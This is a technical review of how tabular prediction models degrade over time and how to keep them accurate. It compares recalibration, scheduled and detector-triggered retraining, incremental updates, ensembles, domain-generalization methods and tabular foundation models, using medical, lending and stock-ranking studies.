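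Even the simple correction needed a fair number of cases to be reliable. With 1,000 new students, it brought both the intercept and the slope close to their ideal values in 76% to 88% of repetitions, and with 2,000, in 92% to 100%. A lender with a 3% default rate would need over three times as many loans to observe as many defaults as there were positive cases among the students. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, refits the full model on a sliding window of 2,000 patients.

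Updating can also add error when there is little to correct. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Simon and colleagues in which suicide risk models performed stably over about 13.1 million later visits, and redeveloping them annually brought no consistent benefit. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that, in a simulation with a constant event rate, updated models were less well calibrated than the model that was not updated. When the event rate drifted, updating helped, while the unchanged model's calibration intercept moved steadily away from zero.

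### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

The broader clinical evidence also favors small updates if the aim is calibration. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, searched 4,457 publications and found only 15 that had tried a remedy for temporal shift in medicine. All 11 studies that evaluated calibration found that it got worse over time. Only three of the 12 that evaluated ranking found a decline, and all three used records from the same Boston hospital.

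Every study that tried recalibration reported better calibration, but often no better ranking, as the formula implies. Refitting improved calibration in five studies, but often by no more than recalibration did. In the Boston records, a new record-keeping system had made the ranking worse. Refitting on the previous year's data protected against this, as did having clinicians group features that recorded the same thing. Mapping codes automatically did not help.

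The review has limited relevance to the models that companies now use for tables. Thirteen of the studies used logistic regression, and only one used gradient boosting. New coefficients may do little to improve a logistic regression with a few well-known risk factors. The XGBoost model in Perth had more complex relationships to learn and enough rows to learn them.

Guo and colleagues describe a procedure by Davis and colleagues that chooses between updates by testing them on the new data. It compares leaving the model alone, recalibrating it and refitting it, then selects the simplest option that is statistically indistinguishable from the more complex ones. It selected larger updates when calibration had deteriorated more or when more new data were available.

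Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, compared this procedure with never updating and with a full refit every year, using two kinds of logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. The procedure mostly selected occasional recalibration, and models updated this way were better calibrated than under either alternative. The four models differed in their need for updates, so a schedule that suits one may be wrong for another trained on the same data.

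*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* takes a similar approach. In a prostate cancer example, the procedure selected an intercept correction of 2.58, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds by about 13. In a separate test, a full revision was significantly better than the original model, but it overfitted the new patients.

Such tests are less reliable when samples are small. Schnellinger and colleagues also tried the closed testing procedure. With one quarter of data, it selected a full refit five times in 24 quarters, and its overall AUC was 0.575, worse than never updating. With two quarters of data, it never selected a refit, and the AUC was 0.601. Always correcting the intercept did at least as well in both cases.

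With large samples, a test may favor an update whose benefit is too small to matter. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that these procedures test for statistical rather than clinical significance. The procedures also do not check whether the chosen update makes the model accurate enough to use.

### Fixed schedules and drift detectors

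An operator can update a model on fixed dates or wait until a detector signals a problem. The developers of QRISK, a British risk score for heart disease and stroke, update it every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) built a detector that continuously compares predictions with outcomes, arguing that fixed schedules can be inefficient and sometimes harmful. *Implementation of a dynamic model* (Tanner et al., 2024) tested both approaches on ten years of cystic fibrosis data and found that proactive and reactive updating each performed better than leaving the model unchanged.

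*On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023) compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by a detector, using models that predicted failing jobs in a Google computing cluster and failing disks at the storage company Backblaze. The detector, DDM, triggered retraining when a model's error rate rose significantly. Performance was statistically comparable to that of scheduled retraining, with 77% to 85% fewer retrainings on the Google data and 65% to 82% fewer on the Backblaze data.

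DDM needs the outcome of every prediction, so it saves computing and deployment work but not the effort of obtaining outcomes. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, used the same two data sources but based their retraining triggers on the features alone. One trigger applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares two distributions, to all the features. The other, McUDI, applied it only to the features that mattered most to the model. The numbers of retrainings are averages over ten random seeds.

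| Strategy | Disk failures, AUC | Disk failures, retrainings | Job failures, AUC | Job failures, retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.90 | 0 of 25 | 0.83 | 0 of 14 |
| KS test on all features | 0.91 | 25 of 25 | 0.86 | 11.9 of 14 |
| McUDI | 0.91 | 23.4 of 25 | 0.86 | 12.5 of 14 |
| Every period | 0.91 | 25 of 25 | 0.87 | 14 of 14 |

The triggers fired almost every time, so they worked much like fixed schedules. McUDI cut the number of rows experts had to label by only 6% for disks and 9% for jobs. A likely reason is that the KS test detects very small changes in samples this large. A week of disk records has about 135,000 rows, and with two samples of that size the test is significant at the 5% level when the cumulative distributions differ by as little as half a percentage point, which is less than nearly all real datasets vary from week to week.

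For the disks, 25 retrainings raised the AUC by only 0.01 in total, so a good trigger would have started one rarely, if at all. The operator needs to know whether the expected improvement justifies retraining.

A simple model shows how the cost affects the schedule. Suppose each retraining costs K, including the work of checking and approving the new version, and that each month of model age adds c to the monthly cost of errors. If the operator retrains every T months, the average monthly cost is

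K/T + cT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2K/c). If retraining costs the lender $20,000 and each month of age adds $1,000 to its monthly losses, it should retrain about every six months. If retraining cost four times as much, the best interval would be twice as long.

The formula assumes steady drift. If losses come mainly from occasional breaks, a fixed schedule retrains unnecessarily in quiet periods and too late after a break, so a trigger is more useful. Energy use can also matter, as well as money. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) examines the energy that retraining uses and includes a detector that works without outcomes.

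A trigger can also fire for a reason that retraining does not address. Davis, Walsh and Matheny report that in the first year of a suicide risk model at Vanderbilt, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients for each one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 the number jumped, and the median from then on was 136. The medical center had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, and in the original group the number was only 22.

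### Late outcomes

The transplant trial did not account for the delay before outcomes are known. It updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, although nobody could have known the first group's one-year survival by then. In real use, each update would have relied on patient data at least a year older.

The delay weakens the case for updating but does not remove it. Mortality after transplants fell by 4.6 percentage points between the midpoints of the two periods, which are four and a half years apart, or about one point a year. If the decline was steady, an extra year's delay would have made the corrected predictions about one point too high. Without any updates, the predictions would have been too high by more than four points on average. A lender can make the same comparison with its own default rates. If they fluctuate from year to year instead of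 following a trend, a late correction may move the predictions in the wrong direction.

### Outcomes that the model has influenced

A harder problem arises when people act on the predictions, because successful treatment makes a model seem to overestimate risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis.

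Suppose the model correctly gives 1,000 such patients a 30% risk of low blood pressure, and doctors respond with early treatment that halves the risk, so 150 patients develop it instead of 300. An intercept correction based on these patients would lower their predictions to 15%, even though the risk without early treatment is still 30%. If doctors treat only patients above 20%, the next 1,000 patients get no early treatment, and 300 of them develop low blood pressure.

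Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback using 130,000 critical care admissions from two health systems. According to HealthDay (2023), a model that predicts deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, so losing it means more false alarms. A likely explanation is that treatment had saved some high-risk patients, and the retrained model learned from their records that such patients tend to survive. The researchers also simulated hospitals that introduce a second model after the first or use two at once, and found no updating method that worked in every case.

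The size of the loss depends on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works, and the researchers had to assume both. Retraining is much safer if staff mostly ignore the alerts or if their actions don't change the outcome. The Perth model may be one of the safer cases, because it was meant to forecast the total number of beds rather than guide individual patients' treatment.

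Mount Sinai, the New York health system where Vaid works, quotes Vaid's recommendation that hospitals track the people whom predictions affect. Retraining could then account for their treatment. Leaving them out would remove most of the high-risk patients, who are the most important ones for training the model. Hospitals could also hide the scores for a random group of patients so that the predictions don't affect their outcomes, but this is hard to justify once doctors believe that the alerts save lives.

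Keeping old data may also help. Guo and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model's false positives influenced later labels, and refitting on all available data protected the model better. This is a reason to use the full history, even where drift alone would favor a short window.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, more of those patients die, and the deaths seem to confirm the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyzes such cases and finds that a drop in a model's ability to rank patients can be a sign that using the model has helped them. A detector based on accuracy would therefore flag the beneficial model for retraining and leave the harmful one in place.

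## Trials of incremental updating and ensembles

Incremental updating adjusts the existing model using new rows instead of training a new one from scratch. This takes less computation than a full refit and may let the operator delete old records. An operator can also leave old models unchanged and combine their predictions with those of newer ones in an ensemble.

### How the updates work

Linear models and neural networks learn from new rows through gradient steps. Suppose the lender's logistic regression gives a borrower a default probability p, and the loan ends in default (y = 1) or repayment (y = 0). Each weight w then changes to

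w + η(y − p)x

where x is the value of that weight's feature and η is the step size. The intercept follows the same rule with x = 1. If p is 0.08 and η is 0.1, a default raises the intercept by 0.092 and a repayment lowers it by 0.008. As long as 8% of such borrowers default, these changes cancel on average. If the rate rises to 12%, the predictions climb.

The model stores no rows, and the influence of old ones fades gradually. When gradient steps track a simple average, each new row multiplies the weight of all earlier rows by 1 − η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, the latest 69 rows have half of the total weight, so the step size acts like the length of a window. In a neural network, all predictions depend on the same parameters. Steps that fit this month's applicants can therefore worsen predictions for a type of borrower who did not apply, which is called catastrophic forgetting.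 Mixing some old rows into each update reduces this problem.

A boosted model can take in new data by adding trees. Suppose a delivery company's model predicts 30 minutes for rainy evenings, but recent orders have taken 36. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first new tree adds 0.6 minutes, the second adds 0.54, and after 20 trees the prediction is about 35.3 minutes. The old trees remain, so predictions barely change where the model already fits the new rows, but the model grows with every update. Alternatively, the company can keep the trees' splits and recalculate only the leaf values. This replaces outdated averages but cannot add a split for a new type of vehicle.

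*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) presents a third method, which changes existing trees in place when someone adds or deletes rows. A company could use it to add the newest month and delete the oldest. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, adding one row took 0.035 seconds, about 15 times faster than training LightGBM, but adding 1% of the rows was only 1.5 times faster. Training LightGBM took only about half a second, so the time saved hardly matters for a table of this size.

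Streaming forests grow their trees row by row. Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, describe the usual design. Each branch keeps running statistics instead of rows, and splits once one feature is clearly better than the next best. The required lead comes from the Hoeffding bound,

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of rows that have reached the branch, R is the range of the quality measure and δ is the accepted probability of error. With R = 1 and δ = 0.0000001, the lead must be 0.09 after 1,000 rows and 0.03 after 10,000.

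In an adaptive random forest, a detector monitors each tree's errors. When a tree's errors start to rise, the forest begins training a new tree in the background, and if the detector confirms the drift, the new tree replaces the old one. The forest keeps its other trees but loses everything the old tree had learned, including patterns that may return next winter. Streaming gradient-boosted trees similarly reset only some parts of the model.

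Updating a tabular foundation model only requires giving it a different table, so updating and refitting are the same thing. Once a row is removed from the table, it no longer affects the model's predictions.

### Gradient steps against periodic refits

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared incremental updates with full refits for a linear classifier. One test used Lending Club loans, in streams of 50,000 that paired years from before and after changes in lending policy between 2012 and 2016. Another test was to detect attacks in records of network traffic. The table gives the average accuracy after the drift.

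| Between refits | Full refits | Loan defaults | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model frozen | None | 0.489 | 0.287 |
| Model frozen | Periodic | 0.704 | 0.844 |
| Update after every row | None | 0.715 | 0.960 |
| Update after every row | Periodic | 0.702 | 0.957 |

Full refits gave no further benefit when the model was already updated after every row. On the loan data, they slightly lowered accuracy because each refit used a small set of recent rows and discarded what the model had learned before.

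The incremental model changed up to 50,000 times, while the schedule allowed at most 20 refits, so this result doesn't show that gradient steps are a better way to learn from the same data. Even with so many more updates, the incremental model gained only about one percentage point on the loans. Dasari also gave the model each outcome immediately after the prediction, which no lender could do.

The drift was also unusually severe. The frozen model was less accurate than a coin flip on the loans, whereas models in the yearly replays usually lost a few points. Dasari imposed artificial drift patterns on both datasets and excluded datasets on which a frozen model did not get worse. In one excluded dataset, on card fraud, 190 of the 428 features shifted, but performance did not consistently fall.

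*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) reports that incremental repair of boosted trees mostly kept at least 99% of the F1 of complete retraining, with the largest time savings for XGBoost. The experiment revised the rules that define the labels, so the method could work out exactly which past rows were affected. Nobody has a list of affected rows when the shift comes from rising rents or improving treatments.

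### Foundation models with a window of recent rows

*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) compared foundation models, given the latest 1,000 labelled rows, with streaming methods on nine datasets. Each model predicted one row at a time and received the outcome before predicting the next. The table shows accuracy on three datasets with real dates, average accuracy over all nine, and the time per prediction. The tasks for those three datasets are to predict whether the electricity price in New South Wales goes up or down, whether it rains (using 50 years of daily weather records), and which of ten households a smart-meter reading from Los Alamos belongs to.

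| Method | Electricity | Rain | Meters | Average of nine | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last outcome | 0.853 | 0.680 | 0.011 | 0.413 | 0.2 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.900 | 0.798 | 0.683 | 0.791 | 6 |
| EvoAutoML | 0.928 | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 37 |
| TabPFN, first version | 0.917 | 0.814 | 0.736 | 0.805 | 103 |
| TabICL | 0.944 | 0.818 | 0.906 | 0.860 | 58 |
| TabFM | 0.950 | 0.820 | 0.926 | 0.869 | 167 |

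EvoAutoML continually adjusts a population of streaming models. TabFM, a large model from Google, did best on eight of the nine datasets. Lourenço and colleagues' version of the original TabPFN averaged 0.804, about the same as the best forest (0.803), although they had reported that the original TabPFN consistently beat tree ensembles. Most of the advantage here therefore comes from newer foundation models.

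The study did not test an XGBoost model refitted on a schedule, so it does not show that a company should replace such a model with TabFM. Its tables of 1,000 rows are tiny by commercial standards. Cost is a smaller obstacle for many uses. At cloud prices, a million predictions cost $26 with TabFM and $0.67 with an adaptive random forest, so a lender with 100,000 applications a year would pay less than $3 a year for TabFM.

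When Verma and colleagues replaced TabICL's table every 1,000 rows instead of after each one, its accuracy at predicting rain fell only from 0.818 to 0.808. Each row in that dataset is one day, so the model went almost three years between updates. The same change lowered accuracy on the meters from 0.906 to 0.710. Households probably use electricity differently from one season to the next, and 1,000 rows cover only about 100 days if each household contributes one row a day.

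Foundation models lose about as much accuracy as other methods when outcomes arrive late. With a delay of 1,000 rows, TabFM's accuracy fell from 0.820 to 0.806 on rain and from 0.926 to 0.613 on the meters. The forest's accuracy fell from 0.798 to 0.783 on rain and from 0.683 to 0.419 on the meters. TabFM was still well ahead only because it had started higher.

A shorter window can help a model recover faster from a sudden change, but a longer one can improve accuracy when the data has no such break. On an artificial dataset with a sudden change, TabFM with a window of 50 rows needed 60 rows to regain 90% of its earlier accuracy, while with a window of 1,000 it needed 601. On the rain data, which has no sudden change, TabICL's accuracy rose from 0.788 with a window of 100 rows to 0.818 with 1,000.

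Researchers have also tried other ways of choosing which rows to keep. *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping recent and uncertain examples and removing redundant ones. When Verma and colleagues tested this rule with TabICL on two datasets, its accuracy was within 0.003 of that from keeping the latest rows. But it helped on the meters when outcomes were 1,000 rows late (0.638 compared with 0.597), perhaps because varied older rows are more useful when the newest ones are missing. On six TabReD datasets, *TabDivER* found that more varied rows helped TabPFN-v2, which can take only a small table, but could harm LimiX, which already selects relevant rows well.

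Old rows can become useful again when a season or a type of attack returns. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) tests a method that stores rows from past conditions and combines predictions based on those rows with predictions based on the latest window. The method did better than emptying the table whenever a detector found drift.

### Ranking stocks with Numerai's data

In *Deep Incremental Learning for Financial Temporal Tabular Datasets with Distribution Shifts*, Wong and Barahona (2023) combined regular refits with ensembles. Their data came from Numerai, a hedge fund that publishes a table of stocks every week and runs a competition to rank them by expected return. The main dataset has more than 2,100 features and covers 1,070 weeks, from January 2003 to June 2023. Numerai hides the names of the stocks, divides each feature into five equal-sized bins, and groups the returns into five levels.

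Each week's score is a correlation between predictions and returns, with extra weight on the highest and lowest predictions. A return takes at least five weeks to become known. Wong and Barahona left a more cautious gap of 15 weeks between the training data and the first predictions.

Factor-timing models, one of the two kinds of baseline tested, track how strongly each feature has correlated with returns, forecast the next correlations, and use those forecasts as weights in a linear model. These models adapted poorly even with weekly refits. The best smoothing rate was 0.02 in the validation period but 0.005 in the test period, so past data was a misleading guide to how quickly to discount older observations.

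The other baseline was XGBoost with 5,000 shallow trees, refitted every 50 weeks on all data since week 201. Wong and Barahona conclude that regular refits improved performance significantly, but some of their other results suggest a modest effect. Models with 10,000 or more trees, which they never refitted, did about as well as those with 5,000. The 5,000-tree models also ranked the features almost the same way after three years of refits, with a correlation that could exceed 0.9.

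Wong and Barahona trained every XGBoost model from scratch, although the study's title describes the learning as incremental. The incremental part is a second layer that combines the models' predictions. The first-layer models differ in the length of their training data, the number of trees, the target or the features. The second layer either averages their predictions or weights each model using about 25 recent weeks with known returns.

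In the most successful version, each first-layer model left out one of Numerai's ten groups of features. Wong and Barahona also ranked stocks by how much these models disagreed about them, on the theory that stocks they disagreed about more do relatively well in bad periods. A fixed mix gave this ranking a weight of 40%. A switching mix gave it a weight of 60% if it had worked over the previous 50 weeks, and no weight otherwise.

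The table gives the average weekly scores from April 2020 to June 2023. The largest loss is the biggest fall in the running total of weekly scores.

| Predictions | First 150 weeks | Last 20 weeks | All 170 weeks | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerai's example model | 0.0307 | −0.0060 | 0.0264 | 0.261 |
| Average of the ensemble | 0.0302 | −0.0002 | 0.0266 | 0.160 |
| Disagreement only | 0.0006 | 0.0153 | 0.0023 | 0.239 |
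| Fixed mix | 0.0215 | 0.0109 | 0.0203 | 0.044 |
| Switching mix | 0.0283 | 0.0137 | 0.0266 | 0.024 |

The switching mix matched the example model's average score and reduced the largest loss by about 90%. But this result depends on a single bad episode, which Wong and Barahona identified afterwards from the models' poor performance. Each return covers about four weeks, so the last 20 weeks contain only about five separate periods. The result also depends on the choice of ensemble. With three other ensembles, the same switching rule scored between 0.0015 and 0.0069 in those weeks instead of 0.0137.

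These results are weak evidence about how the methods would perform on data about loans or patients. A correlation of 0.027 means that the predictions explain less than 0.1% of the variance in returns. With so much noise, averaging has more random error to remove than in most business tables. Traders also tend to weaken a pattern by trading on it, whereas using a model to predict kidney problems does not change how kidneys work. Because Numerai bins the features and groups the returns, the data largely exclude changes in overall level, such as rising incomes or falling death rates. Changes of this kind caused much of the trouble in the medical replays. The study is more useful as a warning that settings chosen on one period may not suit the next.

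### Combining models from different periods

Suppose the delivery company has one model trained on last year's orders and another trained on this year's. Over the past month, the old model's RMSE was 4 minutes and the new model's was 2. A common rule weights each model by the inverse of its mean squared error, here 1/16 and 1/4, which gives the old model a weight of 20% and the new one 80%. If they predict 30 and 35 minutes for an order, the combined prediction is 34. If last year's conditions return, the old model's recent error will fall and its weight will rise, without refitting.

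If the two models' errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, the combination has a mean squared error of

0.2² × 16 + 0.8² × 4 = 3.2

which is better than the new model's 4. But models of the same city often make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the result is 4.48, worse than using the new model alone. The best weight for the old model is then exactly zero.

Stacking deals with this overlap by fitting a regression to both models' predictions at once. It needs enough recent outcomes to estimate the weights well. In the Numerai study, weights fitted to 25 weeks did not significantly improve on the benchmark when the models differed in training length. When the models used random sets of features, the fitted weights did worse than equal weights.

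Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, used stacking to predict acute kidney injury at the University of Kansas Medical Center. They trained an XGBoost model on patients from 2010 and 2011. For each year from 2012 to 2017, they continued training this model on 80% of the year's patients and also trained a new model from scratch on the same patients. A logistic regression combined the two models' predictions. They tested on the remaining 20% of patients.

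The share of patients with kidney injuries fell from 16.9% in 2010 to 12.8% in 2017. The new model's AUC advantage over the unchanged old model grew over the years, to as much as 0.051. But when the new model was trained on only a quarter of the new data, the old model was still better at predicting any kidney injury from 2012 to 2014. The stacked model beat both in every year, with an AUC between 0.783 and 0.828 when it had all the new data.

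The size of the stacked model's advantage is uncertain because the reported averages conflict. Zhang and colleagues give it an average lead of 0.04 over the new model and 0.02 over the old one. But with all the new data, the new model beat the old one in every year, so the stacked model's lead over the new model must be the smaller of the two.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from stacking. The stacked model drew on patients from 2010 and 2011, who were not in the new model's training data. A single model trained on the old and new patients together might have done just as well, but Zhang and colleagues did not try one. Their test patients also came from the same year as the new training data. In practice, both the new model and the weights would be out of date by the time the hospital used them.

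### Averaging models trained on the same rows

The other kind of ensemble averages several models that differ only in the random choices made during training. Rubachev and colleagues tested this on TabReD's time-based splits. Ensembling improved the average rank of a plain MLP from 5.0 to 4.1, and that of MLP-PLR, which adds learned encodings of the numerical features, from 3.8 to 2.4. Both networks improved on all eight datasets, though often only slightly. For MLP-PLR, ensembling reduced the mean squared error by 4.6% on Sberbank Housing and 2.9% on Weather, but by less than 0.5% on the other three regression datasets.

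These gains do not show that ensembles resist drift. Averaging also helped on an older benchmark without time-based splits, which suggests that it mainly makes models more accurate to begin with. Rubachev and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison of random and time-based splits, so it cannot show whether the gap between the two is smaller for ensembles.

Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the models share, but it can slow the decline in accuracy if the models disagree more on later rows. The ensemble's mean squared error equals the average of its members' errors minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance between their predictions and the ensemble's. Suppose the members' average error rises from 10 to 16 while their disagreement rises from 1 to 3. The ensemble's error then rises by 4, from 9 to 13. If the disagreement had stayed at 1, the ensemble's error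 would have risen by 6, as much as the members' average.

Something like this happened on Sberbank Housing, where the MLPs disagreed more as the test period went on. The ensemble must therefore have removed more error from the later rows than from the earlier ones. But over the whole period it removed only about 5% of the plain MLP's squared error, so it could not have offset much of a large rise in error.

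The Numerai results are also weak evidence that an ensemble declines more slowly. In the first 150 weeks, the ensemble average scored slightly below Numerai's example model, and in the last 20 weeks it scored 0.0058 higher. However, the ensemble's models differed in their features as well as their random choices, so they had more opportunity to make different mistakes than networks trained on the same table.

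## Trials of methods meant to work in unseen years

Retraining, recalibration and incremental updating all need outcomes from the new period. Domain generalization tries to do without them by training on several known periods in a way meant to produce a model that also works in later ones. The baseline is ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all training rows, regardless of date.

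### Penalties for differences between years

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to learn a representation of the data that makes the same final classifier best in every training period. It usually does this with a penalty that is large if scaling the model's output up or down would reduce its error in any one period. Suppose student debt predicted default in 2021 and 2023 but not in 2022, when payments were paused, while the effect of income stayed the same. A model trained with IRM should then rely less on student debt and more on income.

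Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) minimizes the error in the worst period instead of the average error. It does this by giving more weight during training to whichever period has the largest error. If the pandemic year was the hardest to predict, that year will get the most weight, even though the next year may be nothing like it. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) points out that this kind of reweighting uses only observed rows, so it adds no information about cases the training data doesn't cover.

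Distribution alignment penalizes a network when its internal representations or predictions differ between periods. CORAL compares the means and covariances of the representations. Another method uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare the predictions. Adversarial learning trains a second network to guess a row's period from its representation, and trains the first network to make that guess fail. These penalties can all be computed without outcomes, so the lender could include this month's applications in training.

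Alignment can also do harm. If the default rate rises from 8% to 12%, a model whose predictions have the same distribution in both years must predict the wrong average default rate in at least one of them.

### Intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2019

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested all five methods on about 39,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted whether the patient would die within a week, stay more than three further days, need a ventilator within a day, or develop sepsis within a week.

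The drop in performance from using an old model varied by task. It was largest for sepsis, where a model trained on 2008–2010 had an AUC 0.090 lower in 2017–2019 than a model trained on those years. The drop was also clear for long stays but less so for deaths and ventilation.

The researchers then trained each robust method on 2008–2016 and compared it with ordinary training on the same years. They also gave the alignment methods data from up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without the outcomes. The table shows what the sepsis results would mean for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%.

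| Training data | Test years | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with adversarial alignment | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Adding the patients from 2011 to 2016 prevented two missed cases and three false alarms. Adversarial alignment prevented one more false alarm. Across all tasks and methods, AUC differed from that of ordinary training by up to 0.003 in one direction and 0.050 in the other. The larger figure is presumably a loss, since the study concludes that the methods failed.

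Guo and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using validation patients, and most of the chosen penalties were too weak to affect training much. Stronger penalties did not help either. The study did not investigate why sepsis predictions worsened most, but the features included diagnosis codes, and the hospital switched to ICD-10 codes in October 2015. A penalty cannot prepare a model for codes that do not yet exist, but more recent patients' records can include the new codes, which may be why the additional years of data helped.

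### Thirteen methods in Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues used the same database for two of the six tasks in Wild-Time, predicting readmission within 15 days and death in hospital from diagnosis and treatment codes. The other four tasks use images or text. For the two hospital tasks, they trained models on data from 2008–2013 and tested them on later admissions. The table shows some of the 13 methods. Elastic weight consolidation, an incremental method, limits changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data.

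| Method | Readmission, accuracy | Death, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, tested on 2008–2013 | 73.0% | 0.909 |
| Ordinary training, tested on later years | 61.3% | 0.729 |
| IRM | 56.5% | 0.762 |
| GroupDRO | 56.1% | 0.769 |
| CORAL | 57.3% | 0.780 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 66.4% | 0.621 |

The robust methods did better than ordinary training at predicting deaths and worse at predicting readmissions, while the incremental method did the reverse. The improvement for deaths may be due to chance, because the AUC of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.09 over three random seeds, more than any of the gains. No method was consistently better than ordinary training across the six tasks.

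The medical tasks were a difficult test for methods that look for stable relationships. MIMIC-IV gives dates only as three-year groups, so the training data contained just two periods to compare. If a relationship happens to be the same in both, the training data contain no evidence that it could change.

Yao and colleagues included only datasets with gradual shifts and large drops in performance. The average drop of 20% is therefore not typical of data in general, but it left the robust methods plenty of room to improve performance.

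Purely tabular benchmarks have given similar results, mostly for shifts between places or groups. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) summarize three of them in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*. Robust methods did not consistently help in WhyShift or in Wild-Tab, a set of three large regression datasets. In TableShift, some methods slightly narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new data, but each of them performed worse on the familiar data.

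*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* reports a more favorable result for its own method, ADAPT, which trains a model to withstand possible future drift. The researchers trained models on one US health system's records and tested them on patients at another, Duke. A two-year-old ADAPT model performed 2.6% worse than a new one, compared with 11.5% for a model trained on a single year. ADAPT's advantage probably comes partly from training on more years of data. The performance of a maximin model, which like GroupDRO aims for the best worst-case performance, fell only 1.8% over eight years. But it had the weakest worst-case performance when new, with an AUC of 0.731, so its slow decline is only weak evidence in its favor.

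Old records can still be useful after a sudden shift in the data if some newer outcomes are available. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, performance fell sharply starting in October 2015. Adding reweighted records from before that date to the newer training data raised AUC by about 17% over training on the newer data alone. That comparison does not separate the effect of the weights from the benefit of having more rows.

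### Pretraining on hospital records

How a model represents a patient may matter more than the penalty used in training. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on electronic health records from Stanford's hospitals to predict which medical codes would appear in a patient's record the next day. This task needs no labelled outcomes. The network summarizes a patient's history in 800 numbers. The researchers then froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers for each outcome. For comparison, they fitted logistic regressions to thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether a code had appeared in the past week.

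All these models were trained on data from 2009 to 2012 and tested on data up to 2021. For stays of a week or more, the pretrained model's AUC fell by an average of 1.3% in later years, compared with 4.5% for the simple features. For transfers to intensive care, AUC fell by 3.3% with the pretrained model and 8.0% with the simple features by 2017–2021. For readmission within 30 days, the pretrained model's AUC fell more, by 7.3% compared with 4.4% for the simple features. Calibration was sometimes better and sometimes worse.

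Guo and colleagues suggest that the network learns relationships among codes that are more stable than the link between any single code and an outcome. The input may also have helped, because the network receives each code together with the broader categories above it. For example, a detailed code for earwax also counts as a disorder of the external ear. These broader categories may stay the same when a hospital changes its detailed codes, and the simple features apparently lacked them. However, pretraining itself probably helped too, because networks of the same design that were trained directly on each outcome ranked patients no better than the pretrained one, and sometimes worse.

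Larger pretraining sets improved the results further, but they also included newer records. The smallest set had 36,000 patients from 2009–2012, and the largest had 1.8 million from 2009–2019. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from size.

The closest work to a replication is *MOTOR* (2023), which pretrained a larger model on up to 55 million patients' records to predict the time until medical events. The model was tested on 19 tasks in three databases. The paper also reports greater robustness to changes over time. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* examines how a model transfers between hospitals, so it does not show how well the model works in later years.

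### Giving the model the date

A model can follow a trend or a season only if its inputs include information about time, but modellers often discard the timestamp as noise. Cai and Ye examined what a plain MLP had learned from TabReD's Homesite Insurance data, which has weekly and yearly cycles and a trend. The network's internal representation distinguished weekdays from weekends but had lost the other patterns.

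Their remedy is to encode the timestamp t as a set of waves. For a cycle of length T, the encoding is

Fourier(t, T) = [sin(2πkt/T), cos(2πkt/T)] for k = 1, 2, …, K

where a larger K allows more complicated shapes within the cycle. Cai and Ye use cycles of a day, a week, a month and a year. A learned layer combines the waves, and the timestamp itself can be added, on a standardized scale, to represent a trend:

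Temporal(t) = [ReLU(Linear(all the waves)), standardized t]

ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

For a weekly cycle with k = 1 and Monday as day 0, Monday becomes (0, 1), Thursday (0.43, −0.90) and Sunday (−0.78, 0.62). This places Sunday close to Monday, whereas on a scale from 0 to 6 they would be at opposite ends. Future Mondays also have the same values as past ones, so the model can apply what it has learned without extrapolating.

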